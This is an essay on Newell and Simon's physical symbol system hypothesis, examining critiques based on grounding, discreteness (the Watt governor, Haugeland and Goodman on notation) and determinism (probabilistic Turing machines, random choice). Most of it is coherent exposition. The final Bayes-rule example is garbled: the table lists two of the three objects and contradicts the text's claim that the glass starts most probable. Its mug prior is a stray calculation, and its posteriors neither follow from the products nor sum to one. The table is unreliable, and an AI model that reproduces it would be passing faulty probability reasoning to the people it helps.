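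Vera and Simon can also exclude the thermostat, because they require much more of a symbol system than of a symbol. The system must be able to build complex structures out of patterns, and store and modify them in memory. The thermostat would therefore not be a physical symbol system, even if its strip were a symbol.

The same requirement causes trouble for Vera and Simon's view of ALVINN. The network's units respond to the road, and their activity determines how the vehicle steers, so it is easy to find symbols there by the broad definition. But ALVINN turns each image into a steering direction without building a stored description of the road that it could later change or combine with something else. Training alters its connections, but the network has no expressions for them that it could inspect or rewrite. Newell and Simon's 1976 requirements, which include an expression for every process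 the machine can carry out, rule it out even more clearly. ALVINN may contain symbols in Vera and Simon's sense, but it does not follow that it is the kind of system the hypothesis is about.

Their better defence is that the same system can have more than one useful description. They allow that a language of neurons may be better than a language of symbols for events that last a few milliseconds, but they think it "probably almost essential" to talk about symbols for events of several hundred milliseconds. This makes the hypothesis a claim about which description explains behaviour at a given timescale, which researchers could test case by case. It is also weaker than Newell and Simon's 1976 claim that intelligent systems have a particular architecture.

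The Navlab vehicle combined neural networks with symbolic planning. Vera and Simon quote Pomerleau and two colleagues, who wrote in 1991 that the networks were good at reacting, as in following a road or avoiding obstacles, but had "limited capability for the symbolic tasks" that an independent journey requires. The networks could not decide to turn left to reach a destination, or determine that a different network should take over after the vehicle turned from a one-lane road onto a two-lane road. Navlab therefore also had an internal map and a planner, which overrode the network when the vehicle had to choose a route.

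Vera and Simon take this combination as support for the hypothesis, and on the strict reading it is some support. The vehicle needed composable symbols to decide where to go, and following a road is too narrow a skill to make ALVINN a counterexample to necessity. But Newell and Simon had listed robots that manoeuvre in real space and time among the cases where programs fell furthest short of people. ALVINN made progress on that problem by learning from a driver's example, without the stored, recombinable expressions central to their definition.

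## Where the three assumptions come from and why they were made

In *Symbol Emergence in Robotics*, Taniguchi, Nagai and colleagues (2015) survey work on robots that learn words from what they see, hear and touch, with the aim of building robots that people would still enjoy dealing with after years together. They think the physical symbol system hypothesis was a bad starting point for their field. In their view, it inherits from symbolic logic the assumptions that people can divide the world into discrete symbols and that the resulting system is "deterministic and static."

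Taniguchi and colleagues' main example is predicate logic, which describes the world by naming things and stating their properties and relations. A programmer who wants a robot to know that a cup is on a table might write On(cup, table). To write this, the programmer must first decide that the world contains cups and tables, and that one thing either is or is not on another. Each word also has one fixed meaning, so "cup" cannot later come to mean a trophy, and two people cannot disagree about whether an egg cup is a cup. Taniguchi and colleagues do not define "deterministic", but they seem to mean this fixed link between words and things at least as much as the absence of chance.

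They think the same habit shaped robotics, where researchers tend to treat a symbol as an item in a robot's memory that corresponds to one word. As an example, they mention a group who gave the name "proto-symbol" to a stored model of a humanoid robot's whole-body movement. The example supports only part of their criticism, because the proto-symbol is a separate item in one robot's memory but is not deterministic. It is a hidden Markov model, which assigns probabilities to sequences.

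### A useful approximation

Taniguchi and colleagues accept that the assumptions have helped to solve many problems. They call the assumptions an approximation and compare them to others, including linear control theory, in which engineers treat a machine's response as proportional to its input, although few real machines behave that way. For example, the force that pulls a pendulum back is proportional to the sine of its angle, but the mathematics is much easier if the force is treated as proportional to the angle itself. This overstates the force by about 0.5 per cent at 10 degrees, which hardly matters, but by 57 per cent at 90 degrees.

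Taniguchi and colleagues also draw a comparison with the thermodynamics of systems in equilibrium, which have settled, such as a gas at the same temperature throughout a sealed tank. The theory has been very useful to engineers, but a candle flame never settles, and lasts only while wax and air keep flowing into it. They think a language is more like the flame, because its speakers keep changing it.

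The comparison with control theory makes symbolic logic look better justified than it is in one respect. Engineers can calculate the error in the pendulum approximation at any angle and stop using it when the error gets too large, but nobody has a similar formula for how far a conversation departs from fixed meanings. The comparison also does not quite fit Newell and Simon, who claimed that generally intelligent systems really are symbol systems and never offered the hypothesis as an approximation.

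According to Taniguchi and colleagues, people who forgot that they were using an approximation missed three features of human symbols:

- Human symbols are grounded. A symbol has no meaning until somebody interprets it or connects it to something outside the symbols.
- They are dynamic. No objectively correct set of symbols exists that an authority could lay down for a whole society.
- They are social. The representations in one person's head are not the same as the language that person shares with others.

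Of the three objections, the last two contradict the assumption that symbols are the same for everyone and never change. The first, about grounding, is separate. None of the three counts directly against discreteness, since people could argue over and constantly revise a vocabulary of perfectly distinct words.

### The charge and the 1976 lecture

Newell and Simon do not list these assumptions, and Taniguchi and colleagues quote no passage from them when they criticize the hypothesis for making them. Parts of the lecture suggest the opposite. Newell and Simon define a symbol system as a machine that produces an "evolving collection of symbol structures", and they remark that people would now call formal logic nondeterministic, because its rules permit many steps without determining which one to take. The criticism is therefore an interpretation of their work, based on the argument that logic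 makes these assumptions and that the hypothesis makes them too because it grew out of logic.

Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason to doubt that argument. When George Boole published *The Laws of Thought* in 1854, he identified logic with thinking. By about 1910 logicians had dropped that idea and were using logic to examine the foundations of mathematics. Newell says that logic later entered artificial intelligence as part of the technology for making machines do things, and not as a theory of thought. The Logic Theorist fits his account, since it worked on formulas of logic but found its proofs by rules of thumb. If Newell is right, researchers could use the logicians' methods without believing that the world has the structure of a logical formula. (He warns readers that he is a partisan in some of this history.)

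But researchers can pick up an assumption without ever stating it. Newell observes that scientists' intuitions about what matters and which problems are solvable depend strongly on the kind of system they use to build theories. Someone who spends years writing programs that match one expression against another may come to see every problem as a matching problem. That would explain how the assumptions spread through robotics even if Newell and Simon never held them.

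The two sides also use "symbol" differently. Taniguchi and colleagues adopt Luc Steels's distinction between c-symbols, the symbols of computer science, and m-symbols, the meaningful symbols that people use with each other. Newell and Simon's definition covers c-symbols. It describes what happens inside one machine and does not require two machines to have the same symbols. The complaint that the hypothesis treats symbols as the same for everyone is about m-symbols. It is partly justified against Newell and Simon, but only because they also wanted to explain human symbolic behaviour, which they said arises because people are physical symbol systems.

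### Why discrete, predictable programs were attractive

By the late 1950s logic had supplied a precise notation, and list processing and LISP had made it practical to store and change expressions on a computer. In a passage that Port quotes, Newell wrote as late as 1980 that people programmed artificial intelligence almost exclusively in list-processing languages.

Discrete states also have an engineering advantage. In the 1940s engineers built both analogue and digital computers. Analogue computers represented a quantity by something continuous, such as a voltage. They were fast, but Newell notes that their accuracy had a built-in limit. Digital computers used discrete states and were slower, but a programmer could make them as accurate as needed by using more digits.

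Discrete states can also be copied without errors building up. Suppose a circuit uses five volts for 1 and zero volts for 0. If noise lowers a 1 to 4.8 volts, the next circuit still reads it as a 1 and outputs a fresh five volts, which removes the error. In an analogue computer, 4.8 volts might be a correct value or a 5 altered by noise. The circuit cannot distinguish the two, so the error remains and each further copy adds another. This matters for a program like the Logic Theorist, which copies a formula, changes the copy and then works on the result, because a single wrong symbol produces a different formula and could ruin the whole proof.

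This is a good reason to build machines out of discrete states, but not a reason to think that the world is discrete. A digital computer can store a room's temperature to as many decimal places as anyone likes.

Predictable programs are also easier to learn from. Newell and Simon treat every new program as an experiment, and point out that nobody has to build a hundred copies of a theorem-prover to show statistically that its search has become unmanageably large. Running it a few times and inspecting the program is enough. This works best when the program does the same thing each time.

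The fixed vocabularies probably came partly from how researchers divided up the work. Newell recalls that from about 1955 to 1965, people in artificial intelligence concentrated on programs that could perform a task. People in pattern recognition and in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, were interested in learning. A programmer who only wants a program to perform a task can write in all its symbols by hand without needing to ask where they came from.

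### Easy tasks and weak rivals

The early puzzles and games suited the tools available, and Newell and Simon say that these were the easy, well-structured tasks. When a task is limited in scope, they write, people can accurately foresee every variation in the environment. They expected the need for intelligence to become more obvious once computers had to handle "the full contingencies of the natural world."

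According to Newell, researchers who worked with continuous quantities concentrated on recognising printed characters, speech and images, while those who worked with symbols chose games, theorems and puzzles. Each group took the tasks that its methods handled most easily. Symbolic programs were therefore tested mostly on problems where assuming discreteness and fixed rules did no harm. The two groups also stopped meeting, and by 1971 the main international conference on artificial intelligence had decided to reject papers purely about pattern recognition.

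The best-known rival was the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt proposed in 1957. According to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018), Rosenblatt intended it to depend on probabilities instead of deterministic principles, and to get its reliability from statistical measurements of large numbers of elements. It learned to give the same response to every image in a class. Rosenblatt had much larger ambitions for the project, including language translation and inductive reasoning. Then in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a perceptron with one layer could not even compute "exclusive or", which means detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on.

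Chauvet says that symbolic programs still seemed more successful than neural networks, even after critics had questioned the exaggerated claims made for symbolic programs. Neural networks needed an enormous amount of calculation to recognise a simple pattern, whereas symbolic programs proved theorems and solved hard logic puzzles with relatively little.

Newell made the same comparison in 1980, writing that advances with symbol systems "far outstrip" those from neural networks, from robots driven directly by circuits, and from attempts to recognise patterns with analogue computation (quoted in Rosenbloom, 2023, *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*). That was a reasonable judgement at the time, but the approaches had mostly been applied to different tasks, and whether proving a theorem is a greater achievement than recognising a face depends on what someone thinks intelligence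 is for. Rosenbloom, who worked with Newell, thinks the argument has lost much of its strength now that neural networks are better at many of the tasks that intelligent action involves.

Some of the reasons for these assumptions had little to do with evidence. According to the Open University's *Symbolic AI and Cybernetics*, cybernetics researchers mainly sought understanding, while artificial intelligence researchers promised working systems soon and had impressive early results. The two fields competed for research money, and the computers of the time may have been too weak for cybernetics.

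### Chess and the kitchen

The approximation is exact in chess, which helps explain why it was so tempting. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, chose the game partly because its "discrete structure" suits a digital computer, and because its rules sharply define both the permitted moves and the goal. The paper appeared before any of Newell and Simon's programs.

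A square on a chessboard is either empty or occupied by one of six kinds of white piece or six kinds of black piece, which gives 13 possible states. Shannon represents these by the whole numbers from −6 to 6, so 64 numbers describe the board. A full description of the position also includes facts such as whose turn it is and whether the kings and rooks have moved. Exactly where a piece stands within its square and how well it is carved make no difference to the game. Each legal move turns one position into exactly one other, and chance decides only who plays white. Both players use the same rules, which do not change during the game.

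These facts describe the game, but a program that plays it can still use chance and degrees. Shannon points out that a player may choose between moves at random. He also proposes a rough formula for scoring a position that counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5 and a pawn as 1, and adds a tenth of a point for every available move. With perfect play, every position is won, drawn or lost, but nobody can calculate which, so a real player has to judge positions on something more like a sliding scale.

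Suppose instead that someone asks a household robot to tidy the kitchen, where it finds mugs, crumbs and half a sandwich. The mugs are easy to count, but the crumbs are not. Whether the sandwich is food or rubbish may depend on whether its owner has gone to answer the door or left for work. A wet glass may slip out of the robot's gripper, so the same movement does not always have the same result. In "Put that away", "that" refers to whatever the speaker is looking at, so the same words may refer to something else next week.

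Taniguchi and colleagues stress that what people say does not correspond one-to-one with things in the world. To understand a request, a robot has to use the objects present, the situation, and the speaker's habits and history to work out what the speaker intends. "Tidy" may mean clear worktops to one member of the household and clean dishes to another, and both may want more done when guests are coming.

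A chess program can test for checkmate, but the kitchen robot can find out whether the kitchen is tidy only by asking the person who made the request. Shannon considered giving a chess machine a dictionary with the right move for every possible position, and rejected the idea only because it would need about 10<sup>43</sup> entries. Nobody could start writing such a dictionary for kitchens, because there is no agreed way to tell when two kitchens are in the same state.

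A fixed list of objects and their places would still be enough to put most mugs away. It would fail on the sandwich, the letters and any phrase the household invented after the programmer had finished. These failures are strong evidence against programs with a fixed vocabulary, but weaker evidence against the hypothesis, because Newell and Simon require a symbol system to be able to create any expression and change it in any way. A robot that heard the phrase "the guest mugs", stored it, and later corrected its record of which mugs these were would be creating and changing expressions.

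## Discreteness: whether thought is made of distinct, repeatable units

A robot that stores the phrase "the guest mugs" can use it later only if it can recognise another occurrence as the same phrase. The voltages that carry the words may differ slightly each time, and the robot must ignore the difference. Such units are discrete, meaning that each clearly belongs to one type or another and each type can occur repeatedly. Someone who says that the hypothesis assumes discreteness may mean only that its symbols are discrete, but they may also mean that thinking goes in steps, or that the world itself divides into separate kinds of thing.

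### What makes a device digital

Engineers began to contrast "digital" with "analogue" in the 1940s. Haigh writes in *Defining Digitalities I* that the term "digital" came from the way early computers represented digits mechanically, and that people at the time saw immediately that telephone switches and punched cards worked the same way. Haigh argues that an object is digital only because a person or machine reads it as a series of symbols from a finite set.

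In *Analog and Analog* (1981), the philosopher John Haugeland defines a digital device as one that has a set of types, and procedures for writing tokens of those types and reading them back. Under suitable conditions, the procedures must be reliable, meaning they nearly always work, and "positive", meaning they can succeed completely and not just approximately. For example, someone can copy the letter A perfectly well in any handwriting, but someone trying to cut a board exactly two metres long can only get close.

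Nelson Goodman, another philosopher, had asked in *Languages of Art* (1968) what makes something a notation, such as a musical score. He required that no mark belong to two characters, and that for any two characters it be possible, at least in theory, to tell that a mark does not belong to one of them. A system would fail if every difference in the length of a line, however small, made a different character, because no measurement could settle which character a line was. Goodman set similar conditions for what the characters stand for. Each character must apply unambiguously to one range of things, and these ranges must not overlap or shade into each other.

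David Lewis's *Analog and Digital* shows that a representation can be both analogue and discrete. Lewis imagines an analogue computer that represents numbers by electrical resistance. In one version, a contact slides along a wire, so the resistance varies smoothly. In another, a switch has a very large but finite number of positions, and each position puts a certain number of one-ohm resistors into the circuit. The second version has separate states, but Lewis still calls it analogue because the amount of resistance represents the number. By the same reasoning, evidence that the brain represents quantities by other quantities, such as firing rates, would not show that its representations are continuous.

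### What the 1976 definition requires

The 1976 definition of a physical symbol system requires discrete tokens, though it does not use the word "discrete". Newell and Simon describe an expression as "a number of instances (or tokens) of symbols", which implies that the tokens can be counted. They also require that processes can reproduce expressions, and that expressions stay the same until a process changes them. If copying an expression X could produce something between X and another expression Y, the system could not distinguish reproducing X from altering it.

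This implies a limited kind of stepwise processing. If a place in an expression must hold either X or Y, the expression changes from one to the other in a single step, even if the voltage that encodes it rises smoothly. But the definition does not require a clock, or that the system do only one thing at a time. In discussing search, Newell and Simon do say that for most purposes people can treat such a system as if it ran its processes one after another. They reason that a system that can do very little in any short interval might as well do one thing at a time, so dividing its effort becomes a scheduling problem. This simplification is meant for studying systems with limited resources. They accept that a system could search many branches in parallel, but set such systems aside.

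The definition does not require a world with sharp categories. An expression designates something if the system's behaviour can depend on that thing, which need not be a separate object, even though Newell and Simon say that the system exists in "a world of objects". For example, the expression "21.4 degrees" in a heating controller designates a temperature, although temperature has no natural units. Taniguchi and colleagues' objection to dividing the world into discrete symbols is therefore a good argument against many robot programs, but the definition does not assume such a division.

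### An abacus, a recording and the colour turquoise

An abacus bead slides continuously along its wire, but a bead halfway along does not represent a half. The abacus is still digital by Haugeland's test, because the suitable conditions for reading it include that the user has finished moving the beads. Anyone who finds a bead halfway along has to push it to one end or start the sum again. Goodman's condition helps to explain why only beads that touch the bar count, and why there is a stretch of wire where no finished bead belongs. If beads counted whenever they were above the midpoint, nobody could read a bead that stopped very close to it. On a slide rule, by contrast, every position gives a legitimate number, so a slip of half a millimetre produces a wrong answer that looks as valid as the right one.

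A compact disc stores 44,100 samples of a sound wave per second for each channel and rounds each sample to one of 65,536 levels. These samples are discrete tokens, but the air pressure they describe varies smoothly. If the sound contains only frequencies below half the sampling rate, the samples determine the whole wave, including its values between samples. That limit is 22,050 cycles per second, and people cannot hear frequencies above about 20,000. Rounding introduces an error of at most half a level. Discrete tokens can therefore describe a continuous quantity very accurately. A single sample does not stand for a note or a word, however, so whether it counts as a symbol or only as a signal depends on the definition of a symbol, which Touretzky disputed with Vera and Simon.

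Colour words meet Goodman's conditions on marks but not his conditions on what marks stand for. Nobody mistakes the written word "blue" for "green", but light of around 490 nanometres looks blue to some people and green to others. A symbol system can avoid this problem by storing the hue as a number or adding the word "turquoise". But if it has to sort paint into two boxes, it must draw a line somewhere, and then a tiny change in hue can move a tin from one box to the other. People sorting the paint face the same problem.

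### Why thought might need discrete units

One argument carries the engineers' point about copying errors over from circuits to thought. Its premises are as follows:

1. Some thinking takes many stages, and each stage works on the result of the one before.
2. Every physical medium, including nerve cells, adds some noise at each stage.
3. A system can stop the noise from building up only if, like a digital circuit, it gives meaning to a few well-separated values and restores each value to the nearest of them.

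One argument that thinking in many stages needs discrete units is that errors build up when continuous quantities are copied repeatedly. Suppose that each copy adds a random error that is typically 1 per cent of the full range. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total grows with the square root of the number of copies, reaching about 10 per cent of the range after 100 copies and about the full range after 10,000. A system that stores only the top or bottom value of the range, and resets to the nearer one after each copy, goes wrong only if a single error exceeds 50 per cent of the range.

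A critic could object to the third premise that continuous systems can also correct errors, but they need discrete states to do so while storing information. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after every knock, but a bowl with one resting place cannot store anything. To record which of eight things happened, the surface needs eight hollows, which are discrete units. The psychologist Shimon Edelman (2008), in *On the Nature of Minds*, argues more generally that a continuous system with safety margins around its states is, in effect, discrete. He uses this point against the claim that continuous machines are more powerful than Turing machines. Some are more powerful in theory, but only if they can hold quantities with unlimited precision, which no physical device can do.

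The first premise limits the argument more seriously. Someone catching a ball gets a fresh view of it at every moment, so an early misjudgement need not spoil later judgements. The argument applies to thought that must run for a long time without such correction, as in mental arithmetic or planning next week's journey.

A second argument is that people understand sentences they have never met. Their memories are finite, so they cannot have stored every sentence in advance and must build them from a limited stock of parts. Each part has to stay the same across combinations, as "ball" does in "the ball is above the box" and "the box is above the ball", which makes it a discrete unit. A vocabulary of 1,000 words gives 10<sup>15</sup> five-word strings, and even if most are nonsense, enough remain for a lifetime of new sentences. Edelman adds that people can express a finer distinction by using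 a longer string of words, whereas a continuous signal can carry no more distinctions than its receiver can resolve.

The weakest step in the argument for discrete thought is the inference that thoughts are built out of parts because people can recombine ideas. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who can think that the ball is above the box can also think the reverse, and that this requires thoughts to be made of parts. Edelman objects that they mistook one way of producing this ability for a requirement. Neural network researchers have looked for other ways, including patterns of activity that record a combination without keeping its parts separate. If these methods work on a large enough scale, people's ability to have new thoughts does not prove that the thoughts contain discrete units.

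The best evidence for discrete units comes from language. People can write speech down as a row of letters and read it aloud again with few errors, even though its sounds run together. Children learning American Sign Language often prefer to make signs one after another, even where adults overlap them. In Nicaraguan Sign Language, which is only a few decades old, signers first represented movement with overlapping gestures that imitated the event, and later with separate signs in sequence. Edelman cites these cases, which suggest that learners push a shared language towards discrete units. Private thought may not be under the same pressure, because it does not have to pass from one person to another as language does.

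### The Watt governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder based a case against this whole picture on a part of the steam engine. An engine that drives a factory has to turn its flywheel at a steady speed, although the steam pressure and the load keep changing. Somebody could design a governor to do this by calculation, and van Gelder sets out the steps:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
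3. If they are the same, go back to step 1. Otherwise measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, and calculate how far to move the valve.
4. Move the valve, and go back to step 1.

In the programs of Newell and Simon's time, each step took in a representation and passed one to the next. James Watt's governor has no such steps. The engine's flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. The faster the spindle turns, the further out and up the balls swing. A linkage closes the steam valve as the arms rise and opens it as they fall. If the engine speeds up, it gets less steam and slows down again.

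An equation of motion describes the angle θ between the arms and the spindle:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

The left side is the acceleration of the angle. On the right, ω is the speed of the engine and n is the gearing between engine and spindle, so the first term is the outward swing that the rotation causes. The second term is the pull of gravity, g, on arms of length l. The third is friction, r, which makes the arms' swinging die out. When the arms settle, their speed and acceleration are zero, and the equation reduces to cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). For arms half a metre long, the angle is about 28 degrees when the spindle turns 45 times a minute and about 44 degrees at 50 turns, so a small change in speed moves the arms a long way.

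A second equation, which depends on the details of the engine, gives the change in its speed for each setting of the valve. The speed appears in the equation for the angle of the arms, and because the arms set the valve, the angle affects the equation for the speed. Both quantities change continuously, each always influencing the other. Van Gelder concludes that the governor regulates the engine without representations or separate operations, and therefore without computation. He argues that continuous change alone can carry out a task that seems to require calculation, and that thinking may work in the same way, though he does not think that the governor has a mind.

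Van Gelder later proposed "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" as a rival law of qualitative structure. By a dynamical system he means a set of quantities that change together, where the size of the differences between states affects what happens next. The marks 1 and 2 in a Turing machine are different, but not by an amount that affects what the machine does. Timing does not affect its result either. A theorem-prover that runs at half speed finds the same proof, whereas a governor whose arms respond at half speed may let the engine race. Van Gelder thinks cognition is more like the governor in this respect, because people have to act while the world is changing.

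The governor is only an analogy, but experiments also support the dynamical approach. Scott Kelso asked people to wag both index fingers, and at low speeds they could comfortably do so either in phase or in opposite phase. As they sped up, the opposite-phase pattern became unstable and gave way to the in-phase one. When they slowed down again, the opposite-phase pattern became possible only below the speed at which it had collapsed. An equation with one continuous variable, the relative phase of the two fingers, predicts all of this without assuming that the brain sends separate instructions at calculated times. But wagging fingers is very different from planning a journey, and even here the continuous equation produces two distinct patterns with a sudden switch between them.

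*Static-Dynamic Hybridity in Dynamical Models of Cognition* also points out that van Gelder's equation for the arms treats the engine's speed as fixed, as if the valve were disconnected, while the second equation lets it vary. Modelers choose what to hold fixed, just as programmers choose what to represent. The smoothness of the equations therefore does not settle whether the governor has parts with separate jobs. Simon himself did not object to such equations. In 1994 he and Yumi Iwasaki published a method for working out cause and effect in systems that change over time, and *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models* applies it to the Watt governor.

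### Does the arm angle represent speed?

Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, disputes van Gelder's claim that the governor has no representations. He says any representation involves three things: what is represented, what represents it, and what uses the representation. In the governor, the angle of the arms carries information about the speed of the flywheel, and the valve uses the angle to determine how much steam to let through. Watt added the spindle and arms because a flywheel's speed cannot directly move a valve. To understand the machine, someone would first need to learn that the angle registers the speed.

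Van Gelder had anticipated some of this, arguing that the angle of the arms does not even match the speed, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed changes. Bechtel answers that a representation can be wrong or late. A radiation leak detector still represents leaks even if it has only ever given false alarms. Van Gelder's main argument is that speed and angle continually determine each other, a relationship too subtle for the notion of representation to describe. Bechtel sees no conflict, since one thing can stand in for another and also affect it.

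Bechtel has the stronger argument in this exchange, and his account fits Newell's 1980 definition of designation, since the arm angle designates the speed for the valve. But this does not make the governor a physical symbol system. Any angle is a legitimate reading, as on a slide rule, and the governor cannot copy an angle, store it for later or combine it with another. Bechtel separates whether something is a representation from what format it has, and the arm angle represents the speed in a continuous format. Van Gelder is therefore right that useful representation, if the angle is a representation, does not need discrete tokens.

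Some thinking may not resemble the governor, which works because the engine is always there, turning the spindle. Bechtel mentions Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio's argument that tasks such as long-range planning are different because what the planner has to deal with is absent. A governor can't consider what the engine would do tomorrow under a heavier load. The arguments from error correction and recombination are also strongest for these tasks, since the planner gets no fresh measurements and has to combine familiar things in new ways.

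### Both dynamical and symbolic

Edelman thinks that minds are both dynamical and symbolic, partly because he defines computation broadly, as any process that someone or something can interpret as mapping one set of symbols to another. A brick bouncing on a spring and the charge in a suitable electrical circuit follow the same equation, so either can compute what the other does. By this definition, a stone rolling down a hill computes its own position. "Minds are symbolic" is then a very weak claim, as the hypothesis is if every signal counts as a symbol.

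His argument about communication is more substantial. For one system to interpret another reliably, it has to match the other's states with its own. If the states form a continuum, there are too many possible matches to sort through unless something limits them. Discrete states make the matching manageable, and they also resist noise and are easier to learn. Edelman applies this argument inside the head too, which answers the doubt about whether private thought is under the same pressure to be discrete as language. One part of the brain has to interpret another, and a person who holds a goal in mind while doing something else is sending a message to their later self.

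Edelman also suggests that a continuous brain could have discrete states in the form of transient attractors. A transient attractor is a region in the space of a system's possible states where nearby paths converge before moving on, so paths that enter with small differences leave almost the same. Other parts of the brain could treat each such region as a unit. The attractor has to be transient because a system that entered a permanent one would stay there and have no further thoughts. But Herbert Jaeger, who developed this idea, doubts that it covers everything a brain does, and Edelman offers only a general expectation that natural selection would favour such states. These units also fall well short of Newell and Simon's symbols, because the brain may not be able to create new ones at will or use them to designate its own processes.

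Melanie Mitchell, in *Theories of structure versus theories of change*, agrees that an account of cognition needs to describe both structure and change. She argues that researchers need to explain how structures that process information can emerge in a complex dynamical system, and that making computation analogue will not make it relevant to the mind. On this view, the Watt governor is a poor model of the mind because it never develops such structures, and the Logic Theorist is a poor one because its programmers supplied them.

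Nils Nilsson, who defended the hypothesis and helped build Shakey, an early robot that planned its actions with symbols, conceded in 2007 that some intelligent systems need non-symbolic processing, in which programs calculate with numbers. He thought they needed it mostly for perception and movement, as a supplement to symbols rather than a replacement. He knew of no system that reasoned, understood language or made complex plans by non-symbolic processing alone. Language models, which convert discrete pieces of text into long lists of numbers, have since made that point much harder to defend.

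Whether the sufficiency claim survives Nilsson's concession depends on what counts as a symbol. A digital computer stores every number as a row of binary digits, which are discrete tokens by Haugeland's test, and it can do all of Nilsson's numerical processing by changing one row into another. If "symbol" covers those digits, the claim survives. On Touretzky's stricter definition, Nilsson has conceded that symbols alone are not enough for intelligence, even though the machine remains discrete throughout.

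## Determinism: whether symbols allow chance and ambiguity

A die has six separate faces, and nobody can tell which one will come up. A system can therefore consist of discrete units and still behave randomly, so the charge that symbol systems are deterministic needs an argument of its own. It also needs a definition, because people use "deterministic" for at least four properties:

- The present state and input fix the next state. A Turing machine has this property.
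- The rules allow only one move at a time. Chess lacks this property, since White can open the game in twenty ways.
- Somebody who watches the system can predict what it will do.
- Each word refers to one fixed thing.

Rules for manipulating symbols can be nondeterministic without involving chance. Newell and Simon call formal logic "permissive (we would now say nondeterministic)" because its rules leave the next step open, but those rules don't make any step more probable than another. The Logic Theorist worked within formal logic but tried its methods in a fixed order, so its next state was always determined.

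A deterministic system can also be hard to predict. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. A simpler example is the rule "multiply by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16". Starting from 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and 12, which looks haphazard until someone notices that odd and even numbers alternate. Computers produce most of their "random" numbers by more elaborate rules of this kind. Coin tosses are random, but the number of heads in many tosses is highly predictable. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, it falls between 4,850 and 5,150 about 99.7 per cent of the time.

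### What the 1976 definition leaves open

The 1976 definition does not rule out chance. It does not require a process to give the same result each time it runs on the same expression. A program that chose at random which side of an equation to simplify first could still be a physical symbol system.

Two parts of the definition limit where chance can operate. Expressions must be stable, so a memory that garbled its contents at random would not qualify. The system must also be a universal machine, and it can't simulate other machines if its steps go wrong too often. A symbol system must therefore be able to behave reliably when a task requires it, but it need not always do so.

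Newell and Simon also allow for uncertainty in search. They say that chess players and chess programs judge moves by approximate and often mistaken measures of how likely a line of play is to lead to a win. They mention then-recent theorems about search with a probabilistic evaluation function.

One of Newell and Simon's examples, the speech-understanding program HEARSAY, had to cope with ambiguity. "Grey day" and "grade A" sound almost the same, so a program often cannot identify words from their sounds alone. HEARSAY searched in parallel at the levels of speech sounds, words, grammar and meaning. Each search put its hypotheses and evaluations on a shared "blackboard", which the others could use to eliminate candidates. If the speaker was talking about eggs, for example, the search at the level of meaning could rate "grey day" as less likely.

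### Adding a coin to a universal machine

A probabilistic Turing machine has two rules for each combination of state and mark, and tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between them. It computes a function if, for every input, it gives the right answer with a probability above one half. Such a machine might seem able to compute functions that no ordinary machine can. Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro showed in 1956 that it cannot, because an ordinary machine can work through all the possible tosses:

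1. Simulate the first step for heads and for tails, then the first two steps for all four sequences of tosses, then three steps for all eight, and so on.
2. At each length, count how many sequences have led the probabilistic machine to stop with each answer.
3. As soon as more than half the sequences of one length give the same answer, print it.

If five of the eight sequences of three coin tosses end with the answer 7, for example, the ordinary machine prints 7. It always prints an answer eventually, because the right answer's share of the sequences rises towards a probability above one half. It never prints a wrong answer, because all the wrong answers together have a probability below one half.

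The one exception is a biased coin whose probability of heads is a number that no ordinary machine can compute. Tossing it often enough reveals the digits of that number, but each further decimal digit takes about a hundred times as many tosses, so the method has no practical use in robotics.

The proof shows only that the ordinary machine will eventually reach the result. A hundred tosses have about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> possible sequences, and a machine that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. A particular problem may have a much faster method, but the proof does not supply one.

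Random choice can also make a program simpler and harder to fool. Suppose a program must check whether two long formulas in x are equal, and neither contains a power of x above 10. If the formulas differ, they can agree for at most ten values of x. The program can pick a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000 at random and evaluate both formulas at that number, which gives different formulas at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing as equal. If the program always used the same number, anyone who knew it could construct two different formulas that passed.

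Sometimes a system needs to make an unpredictable choice, which computing probabilities alone does not do. In rock, paper, scissors, an opponent who works out a player's fixed rule can win every round, but wins only a third of the time on average against someone who chooses at random.

### Which thing is the cup?

Taniguchi and colleagues use "deterministic" in more than one way. Near the start of their survey, they use it to mean predictable, saying that people would find a robot unexciting if it behaved deterministically on a finite set of hand-coded rules. When they criticise the hypothesis itself, they mainly object to a one-to-one tie between symbols and words or things. A robot programmed to choose its greetings at random would be less predictable, but it might still treat "cup" as the name of one fixed kind of object.

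The 1976 lecture comes closest to this tie in a passage about complex expressions, where Newell and Simon write that the symbol tokens and their relations "determine what object is designated". But this applies to expressions inside the machine. When the robot hears a spoken word, it still has to work out which of its expressions to connect with the sound, and it can get this wrong. Anderson and Perlis quote Vera and Simon's remark that when a stimulus leads a system to create the symbol CAT, this does not guarantee "that there is really a cat out there".

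Suppose someone says "cup" to a robot that is facing a mug, a glass and a bowl. With a true-or-false predicate, the programmer must decide in advance what counts as a cup. If a cup is a drinking vessel with a handle, Cup is true for the mug and false for the other two, and the robot hands over the mug. If any drinking vessel counts, the mug and the glass both qualify, and the robot has no basis for choosing between them. If a cup must come with a saucer, none of the three objects qualifies.

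The robot could instead give each object a probability and update it with Bayes' rule. For each object, it multiplies the probability that the speaker wants it by the probability that she would say "cup" if she did, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In this invented example, it is a hot day and she usually has a cold drink, so the glass starts with the highest probability.

| Object | Probability before she speaks | Probability that she would call it "cup" | Product | Probability after "cup" |
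|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Glass | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
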